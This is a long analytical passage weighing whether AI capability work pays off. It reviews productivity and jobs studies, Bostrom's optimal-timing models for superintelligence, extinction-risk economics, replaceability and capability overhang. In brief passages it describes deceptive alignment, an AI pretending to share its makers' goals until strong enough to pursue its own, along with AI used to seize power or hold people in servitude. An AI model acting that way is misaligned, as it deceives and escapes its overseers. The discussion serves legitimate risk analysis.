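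The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. On the preferred estimate, the average developer submitted about 14 more pull requests in April than the roughly 30 they would have submitted without AI. Each extra pull request therefore cost about $60, before the cost of reviewing it. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it raises useful output by about 6%. That looks like a good purchase, but the company was close to an ideal customer because it set no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code, where the gain was 44%. In code from before 2022, the gain was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

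He and colleagues could not tell how much the additional code was worth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer by following the work of more than 100,000 developers from the first line of code to the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparisons with people who were secretly using AI. With the three generations of tools combined, output rose by these factors:

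| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer with all the AI coding tools writes seventeen times as much code but releases 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown in four large app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones, and the data do not show which.

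Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in book publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the average quality of new books fell.

Still, each generation of tools has added something even at the last stage. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types, was associated with 10% more releases, and agents that write code alongside the developer with 20% more. For all the tools together, the figure is 30%. This supports the claim that better AI is more useful, but a calculation based on commits, which rose by 180%, would overstate the benefit sixfold.

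### Fewer jobs for the young

The value of AI also depends on what happens to the people whose work it does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for job losses in records from the American payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over.

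They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

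Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks, such as writing a program. Where they mostly use it as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One would expect this pattern if AI had taken over some of the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

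Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, suspect that remote work is the cause instead. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as financial analysis and software development, are mostly ones that people can do from home. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and gives them fewer chances to learn from colleagues, so companies might prefer to hire people who already know the job.

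Lambert and Schindler tested the two explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined AI and remote work separately, an occupation with exposure to either that was two standard deviations higher was predicted to have a fall about 5 percentage points larger in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

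The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. The Forked Lightning blog post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. According to Federal Reserve research described in Fortune (2026), remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

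Brynjolfsson and colleagues did adjust for remote work, and it changed little. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 17.9% relative to the least exposed. After the adjustment for remote work, the figure was 15.2%. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference, reducing it to 9.1%. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together reduced it to 8.0%, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 3%. The education adjustment is hard to interpret, because AI may be taking over exactly the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

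Remote work and AI probably both contributed. The decline began before AI tools existed, so AI cannot explain its start, but remote work cannot easily explain why the gap widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, years after people had begun working from home. The 19% should therefore not count as a measure of the jobs AI has destroyed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect, and Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

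Whatever the cause, the loss may last longer than the figures indicate. A company that hires no junior analysts this year will have fewer senior ones in ten years. It won't need them if AI can do the senior work by then, but if AI stays an ordinary technology, the company will still need experienced people and will have stopped training them.

### What else the money and talent could have done

Even a useful technology can cost more than it is worth, and the figures from Jones and Tonetti allow a crude estimate of how much spending on AI would be worthwhile if it never transforms the world. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 4% gain on today's output would be worth about $1.2 trillion a year. If the gain rises evenly from nothing in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2040, it adds up to about $8.4 trillion over the fourteen years, an average of $600 billion a year. Spending that averaged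 more than this would not have paid for itself by 2040, though the benefits would continue afterwards.

An AI industry can reach such a sum quickly. If it spent $100 billion in one year and increased its spending two and a half times a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues report, it would be spending more than $600 billion a year two years later. The industry would presumably stop long before its spending became absurd. But investors who expect superintelligence soon might keep spending at a level that makes sense only if they are right, and they would lose a lot of money if it came late. The engineer who thinks better AI is useful on any timeline therefore has to ask whether it is useful enough to cover what people will spend on it while hoping for superintelligence.

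The $8.4 trillion leaves out health gains that would make it larger. A few more healthy years for everybody would be worth a great deal but would hardly appear in national income. Conversable Economist (2026), which otherwise shares Jones's expectation of modest growth for a couple of decades, suggests that AI could help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer. The estimate also leaves out fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse, which are possible without superintelligence. There is no good figure for the health gains or the harm from misuse.

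The money and engineers that go into AI also have other uses. If investors could earn 5% a year elsewhere, each dollar they spend on AI today has to return about two dollars by 2040 to be the better choice. An engineer who can improve a large AI model could probably also improve a power grid, a vaccine factory or a system for finding tax fraud. The studies of programmers compare work with AI to work without it, so they don't show whether an engineer who builds AI would be more useful building something else.

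Demirer and colleagues provide a clue about where such an engineer could be most useful. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for left and right shoes, since more of one is useless without the other, and very high for two brands of petrol. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at later stages, such as review, which is much closer to the value for shoes.

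In a simplified version with one stage of writing code and one of reviewing it, both equally important, this elasticity gives the formula:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and R is the amount of reviewing, and both start at 1. If AI doubles the code, output rises by 21%. From there, an infinite amount of code would raise output by only another 4%, while 10% more reviewing with no extra code would raise it by about 9%. So once code is abundant, a slightly better way of checking it raises output more than any further improvement in writing it.

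This weakens the claim that capability work is the natural choice for someone who wants to be useful in the late case. Much of the benefit of AI as an ordinary technology now depends on the slow steps needed to put it to use, such as testing, training staff and getting records into a usable form. The database company that offered the engineer a job may be working on one of these steps.

Capability researchers could answer that better AI will remove those steps too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the study period, up from about 19%. If those reviews are good, the bottleneck moves to the next stage, and the engineer who trained the model has helped with both writing and reviewing code. But if the tools approve code without checking it properly, review is still the bottleneck and the company no longer notices it.

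## What is gained and risked if superintelligence comes sooner

Premise 2 of the freeroll argument holds that capability work is worthwhile if superintelligence comes early. The best reason to believe this is the potential medical benefit. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, most of them from disease or old age, and better medicine might one day treat both.

Medical research is short of skilled people, so many promising questions go unstudied. AI that could do the work of a top biologist would end the shortage, since a company could run millions of copies. A cure for cancer that human researchers would have found in 2200 might then arrive around the middle of this century. Everyone who would have died of cancer in between has a reason to want superintelligence sooner.

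Testing the cures and getting them to patients would still take years, but this weakens the case for speed less than it seems to. Even if it takes ten years after superintelligence arrives, a one-year delay in superintelligence still means patients get the cures a year later.

### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose superintelligence would either end all deaths or kill everyone on the day it arrived. If it came a year later, 60 million more people would die waiting for it, or about 0.7% of those alive. Each percentage point of risk that it kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so a year's delay benefits existing people only if it cuts that risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points. People should wait if a year of safety research would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it would lower it only to 9.5%.

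When the risk of catastrophe is high, a smaller reduction in that risk is enough to justify a year's delay, because some of the 60 million people who would die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 50% risk, the delay needs to reduce the risk by just under 0.4 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing. Suppose instead that it cured diseases but people still grew old, giving each person who would have died another ten years. The average person would then lose about fifty years in a catastrophe, the forty they already expected plus the extra ten. The bar falls to about 0.15 points, because people who die during the delay lose only ten years each, much less than people killed in a catastrophe.

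The calculation also omits the poverty, pain and exposure to nuclear war that come with each extra year of waiting, and counting them would raise the acceptable level of risk. That level would fall if the calculation gave weight to people who are not yet born, or to disasters that leave people alive but miserable.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out a much fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him. Everyone alive is in a similar position, because 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die eventually. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which someone who refuses to play is safe.

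A patient who accepts a 20% risk of dying in surgery may be making an excellent decision, but he is not freerolling. So even if the comparison is right, it shows only that building superintelligence early is a good bet.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

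(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure upset many readers. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic favours killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate mass killing differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

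### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between now and never. In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and the question is when to launch. Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *t* is the best number of years to wait and *p* is the risk of launching today. A person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and *r* measures how fast the risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). If the formula gives a negative number, the best date is today.

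The formula weighs the reduction in risk from waiting another year against the deaths during that year. Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by 2 percentage points. Bostrom assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. A fifth of those who die would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. The gain is very slightly larger, and the best wait is eight months.

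If the risk that superintelligence kills everybody starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points, while the loss from waiting is equivalent to only about 1.25 points. The best wait is then 9.4 years. The risk is still very high at that point, just under 19%, but waiting another year would lose more lives than it saved.

Long waits make sense only when safety research is slow enough that reducing the risk takes a long time, but fast enough that the reduction justifies the delay. With the same 50% starting risk, the best policy is to launch at once if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces it so little. If the risk falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and if it falls by 90% each year, the best wait is 1.7 years. At a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 16 years with progress of 10% a year and 58 years with progress of 0.1%, and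 with no progress people should never launch.

The 2.5% death rate makes the model overstate the benefit of getting superintelligence sooner. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths in the coming year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. Forty years is a reasonable estimate of how long the average person has left, but most of the deaths come near the end of that period rather than at a steady rate.

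The death rate of the people alive now will rise as they age, perhaps to about 0.9% in ten years. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, putting 0.9% into the formula raises the best wait from eight months to more than nine years. The correction matters less when safety research is fast. With progress of 50% a year, the best wait rises from 2.6 years to about four.

### Impatience, better lives and very long lives

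People often care less about a benefit the further off it is. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which makes each year worth a little less than the year before. At a discount rate of 3%, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore drops from 97% to about 44%.

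Bostrom then supposes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, which raises the limit again, to about 72%. Even if life became ten thousand times as good, launching at once would not always be justified, because waiting for a safer launch may give people a better chance of reaching that life. When the future is better, a higher discount rate can also favour an earlier launch. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 6.7 years at 3%.

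Finally, an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects 1,390 years than to someone who expects 30. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately. He represents this with a curve that flattens as life gets longer, using a moderate value from health economics research. This lowers the risk limit for launching now rather than never to about 61%.

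These are his best waits for three combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress, with each row adding to the one above:

| What counts | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | None |
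| Plus diminishing value of added years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The wait in the last column ranges from zero to 29 years, although the risk and the rate of progress are the same in every row. Only people's values differ between rows, and they differ by amounts over which reasonable people disagree.

Many people may also be more cautious than the curve in the last row implies. Someone whose preferences follow that curve would refuse to bet all her remaining years on a coin toss that could double them, but she would accept if heads multiplied them by a little over two and a half. With 40 years left, she would bet them all on an even chance of about 102 years. I doubt that many healthy 40-year-olds would take that bet.

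A more complicated model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, favours getting there quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment.

### Priority to the worse off

An average over everyone hides large differences between people. If launching now carries a 20% risk and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts everyone's risk by 2 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year gives up about 4 points in exchange, and should want to launch now. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying gives up less than a tenth of a point, and should want to wait. Their interests almost balance if counted equally, but counting the older person's double would favour launching now.

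Prioritarian philosophers give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date for superintelligence earlier, because the old and the sick have less time to wait for a safer launch, and people with hard lives have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He gives no figures for this effect.

The answer also depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom prefers to judge this by how many years people have left, or by how long their whole lives will be, rather than by how much life they have had so far, which would make the young worse off. He gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, since both face a life of the same total length.

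Another view is that a life is complete after about seventy years, and more years add little. On this view, an early launch offers the old little and could take decades from the young, so the best wait is much longer. Bostrom suspects that seventy years seem enough mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, who seemed to want more life. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

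### People who do not exist yet

All of these models use a person-affecting view, in which the value of an outcome depends only on its effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count. Extinction is far worse on the impersonal view because it prevents every later generation from existing.

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) considered the loss from delay on an impersonal view in *Astronomical waste*. With advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. He still concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace. If people could live there for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total. Cutting the chance of extinction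 by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

On the person-affecting calculation, with its 60 million deaths a year, the same percentage point is worth a delay of about 17 months.

The figure of ten million years holds only if nothing else wipes out humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting would offset the whole percentage point. So there can be an impersonal case for speed too. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, which Bostrom summarises, that faster growth could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, because richer societies spend more on safety. But an impersonal case for speed works only if the other dangers are large, whereas the person-affecting case requires only the ordinary death rate.

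Several commenters thought the person-affecting view was a bad starting point. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill other people to avoid dying. He argued that any earlier generation following this view would have staked everything on the slimmest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

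Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out the parts separately. He also noted that governments spend far more on people alive now than on people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because a government can care more about today's pensioners than about people in the year 5000 and still care whether anyone is alive then.

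Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom had partly anticipated this. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He left the wish for the world not to end to future work.

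One reader reran Bostrom's model that counts only years of life, but assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. The launch came at least four years later in every case that Bostrom had considered.

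### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

Superintelligence could make people richer as well as healthier. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the sake of growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. The faster it falls, the less risk is worth accepting.

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to describe how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however high income gets.

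Stanford's business school describes an example in which AI makes the economy grow very fast but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. People have to decide how long to run the AI before stopping and keeping their gains. Suppose that growth is 10% a year, and that a year of life today is worth six times what a person spends in it. With log utility, wellbeing starts at 6, and each year of growth adds 0.1. The 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 0.06 in the first year, and the loss grows as life gets better. It equals the yearly gain when wellbeing reaches 10, after 40 years. The total risk of extinction by then is 33%.

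The same calculation with higher coefficients gives very different answers:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Jones describes models with log utility as "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk", since they can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. People are much more cautious in models where the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or more.

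Jones finds that caution is still warranted in a singularity, where growth becomes explosive, as long as wellbeing has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 and the same assumptions as before, infinite wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7. It would therefore be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

Longer life is different because it gives people more years to enjoy what they have. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and did nothing for their incomes, the same cautious people would accept a risk of up to 50%, provided they valued later years as much as earlier ones. Bostrom, summarizing earlier work, notes that Jones also found people would tolerate much more risk if AI lowered death rates. The freeroll argument is therefore weaker when the expected gain is money than when it is longer life. An engineer who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich, but not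 to extend their lives much, has little reason to accept more than a small risk.

### Other ways to get the cures

The surgery comparison assumes there is only one operation, but people might get much of the benefit from specialised AI that can only do tasks such as designing drugs or reading scans. Its makers would have to leave out dangerous skills, such as designing viruses. Other proposals include slowing ageing through ordinary research and using biotechnology to make human researchers more intelligent.

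Bostrom agrees that such progress would change the answer. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years does now. In one of his later models, AGI is ready today with a 50% risk, and safety research is fast at first and then slows down. The best wait is 1.3 years at current death rates. It rises to 6.3 years if everyone already has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and to 14.9 years if they also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

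A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he calculates almost everything else in detail. The complaint is fair, because the paper's main tables give other routes no chance of success, and any substantial chance would lengthen the waits in them. Bostrom replied, without numbers, that progress against ageing has been slow. He also worries that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could come first. But he thinks that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

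Other commenters suggested cryonics, in which a company freezes people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If a frozen person had a 50% chance of revival, dying before superintelligence arrived would be only half as great a loss for that person, and waiting would do correspondingly less harm. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that today's methods preserve people well enough, but he points out that hardly anyone signs up.

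### Nobody knows the risk

Every calculation so far requires an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the estimates of people who have thought hard about it differ enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one person put the risk well above 50%. Another, who argued for faster development, admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

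Despite such disagreement, the average estimate of the risk still matters. Suppose somebody thinks the risk today is equally likely to be 1% or 79%, and that it falls by a tenth each year in either case. If she knew it was 1%, she should launch at once. Since she doesn't know, she should use the average, 40%, for which the formula for the best wait gives about seven years. She should wait that long even though there is a 50% chance that the risk is only 1% and she could have launched immediately.

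People also disagree about which outcomes to count as the risk. Bostrom's figures are for human extinction, but he notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. If it spared most people and cured their diseases, they could live longer even under its control, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of building such a system could be as high as 100%. One commenter argued instead that AI could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, and that a model in which death is the worst outcome omits this possibility. Such servitude would be worse if people lived very long lives.

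Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

### If the AI works and the world cannot keep up

Even if superintelligence does exactly what its makers want, it could arrive too early for everyone else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have followed three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations,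 believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

Faster technological change is a problem because not everything speeds up with it. People still need time to think, and parliaments still meet on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The decisions would be hard even at the usual speed. Whoever controls the superintelligence might use it to seize power. Governments would have to deal with new bioweapons and swarms of drones, settle who owns resources in space, and decide whether digital minds have rights. A well-behaved superintelligence could advise them on many of these questions. But some of the problems may arrive before the superintelligence does, and some solutions work only if adopted in advance. Rivals, for example, are much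 more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect enormous benefits from fast progress and do not claim it would be worse than slow progress. A fast decade that begins in 2045 could be as hectic as one that begins in 2030, but the later date would leave fifteen more years to write treaties, test AI advisers and decide who may control the most powerful systems. The break-even calculation should include the value of those years. For existing people, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. A cut of only 0.4 points would fall short, but waiting would still be worthwhile if it also cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.5 points and people thought living under one was as bad as death.

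The extra years help only if somebody uses them, and governments seldom prepare for a danger they can't yet see. Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and leave people less willing to pause when it would help.

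## Whether capability work changes when superintelligence arrives and how safe it is

Premise 4 of the freeroll argument is that capability work does not make a worse case more likely. The simplest defence is replaceability, the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway. If the engineer with two job offers turns down the AI company, it will hire the next person on its list, and superintelligence will arrive on almost the same day. Her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with her and without her, seems close to zero.

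### One hour sooner

Her effect isn't quite zero, because the company presumably had a reason to put her first, and hiring the runner-up would have taken him away from some other job. Suppose her acceptance brings superintelligence forward by one hour. Just under 7,000 people die in an average hour, so if superintelligence would end all deaths, she would save about that many people. But safety researchers also lose an hour. If that raises the chance that everyone dies by 0.0001 percentage points, the expected loss is 8,200 lives, and she has done more harm than good.

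As in the decision table, someone who does a small share of the work contributes little to either the harm or the benefit. If she dismisses her share of the danger because someone else would do the work anyway, she has to dismiss her share of the cures for the same reason. Her choice therefore depends on the ratio between the two.

The AI safety company Conjecture warns in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that if every safety researcher excused a little capability work by saying others would soon do it, their combined effect could be large.

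### How far one invention moved the date

Estimating anyone's effect on when superintelligence arrives is hard even in hindsight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help make AI safe. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. Critics accused RLHF researchers of speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

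Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that people would have developed RLHF sooner or later. A commenter objected that, if so, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano disagreed, because "doing things sooner matters a lot" and is the main effect of most science and engineering. The counterfactual effect of replaceable work is the time between when it was done and when somebody else would have done it.

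Another commenter estimated that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano accepted this figure if total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion, as the commenter thought. An increase of 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and he guessed overall that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The commenter suspected that the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and so sped it up three to five times as much, which would turn a week or two into three to ten weeks.

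They also disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and that OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot on examples of good conversations. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had apparently failed commercially without RLHF, though this relied on outsiders' guesses about its training. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work over the whole period had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

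Changing the arrival date of superintelligence by a few days is a large effect for one person to have. About half a million people die every three days, so under the assumptions used for the engineer, his work either saved several hundred thousand lives or did harm on a similar scale.

Conjecture thought that even a small early gain could have large consequences, because progress is roughly exponential and gains compound. But compounding the gain in ability doesn't increase how much time is saved. If AI's ability doubles every year, a 10% improvement today brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days, whether it is two years away or twenty.

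In the same debate, one participant roughly estimated that the harm safety research does by advancing capabilities is 1% to 10% of the good it does, and probably nearer 1%. Another pointed out that it would be unreasonable to defend pure capability work this way. The engineer at the AI company would speed up capabilities in the same way, but without doing safety research to offset the harm.

### If AI will probably be safe anyway

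Some people accept that capability work makes superintelligence arrive sooner and welcome the earlier arrival. The LessWrong post *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* gives a 50% to 70% chance that alignment will be "solved by default", so that AI ends up with acceptable goals without heroic effort. Its author had worried most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals until it is strong enough to pursue its own. After reading an essay that called this very unlikely, the author concluded that faster progress was good on balance, but later admitted in a note to being overconfident about the exact probabilities.

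In one analogy, AGI is like a genetic upgrade with a 70% chance of being worth +1,000 and a 30% chance of being worth −1,000. The expected value is +400, so people should take it.

This is a reason to have AGI rather than never have it, but capability work mostly affects *when* it arrives. Suppose the 1,000 stands for a thousand good years. Getting AGI a year earlier adds one good year with a probability of 70%, which raises the expected value by 0.7. Each percentage point of extra risk lowers it by 20, so hurrying by a year is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.035 percentage points of risk. Counting the people who would die during that year raises the limit, to about half a percentage point if only people alive today matter, but the answer still depends on how hurrying changes the risk.

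A commenter under *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* similarly objected that someone with a disease that has a 50% to 70% chance of clearing up on its own, and otherwise kills, would keep looking for a treatment. Another commenter, whose essay had changed the author's mind, still considered making AI safer a better bet than speeding it up.

### Using up the overhang

Capability work could easily pass this test if it made AI safer. It might do so by reducing the risk of a capability overhang, which is unused potential that could later produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. Suppose governments banned large training runs for five years while chips kept improving, so that each year the same money bought 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. When the ban ended, a company with its old budget could do a training run 7.6 times as large as its last one. Without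 the ban, it would have reached that size in five smaller steps, and people could have learned something from each.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that many at the company thought the "safest quadrant" combined short timelines to AGI with a slow takeoff, meaning a long period between the first AGI and its far more powerful successors. On this view, an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely because fewer spare chips are available to speed it up.

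*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends the same combination, but only if the safety benefits of a slower takeoff outweigh the years that people lose by starting sooner.

Christiano put rough numbers on this trade. If researchers make today's AI a year more advanced, he thought, they might bring the final date forward by only half a year, because other inputs, such as better chips and newly trained researchers, still take time. People lose a year now but get half a year back near the end, when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study and governments are paying attention. If a fraction *f* of the speed-up lasts to the end, the trade breaks even when one late year is worth

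*v* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

early years. With *f* at one half, a late year has to be worth two early ones. With *f* at 0.8, it has to be worth five.

Christiano, one of the best-known defenders of the overhang argument, thought late years were much more valuable than early ones. Even so, he judged in 2023 that speeding up AI had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He was unsure, and thought he might later decide that faster progress in 2023 had still been good.

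Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is much overhang left to prevent. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, he argues that the world already has far more computing power than AGI would need, and that nobody yet knows the right algorithms. If he is right, finding those algorithms would make all the excess computing power usable for AGI at once, rather than using up the overhang gradually.

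Byrnes also thinks people can't reliably guess which obstacle to AGI will be overcome last. One supporter of the overhang argument had considered a better understanding of the brain dangerous because it would shorten the final stage before AGI. Byrnes replied that the same person could just as well have welcomed it as a way to reach the final stage sooner.

The argument covers only some capability work. Training a larger model uses spare computing power, while building more chips creates it. Better algorithms do some of both, since they let existing chips do more. An AI company that trains large models to keep the overhang small also adds to it if the company orders two and a half times as much hardware every year.

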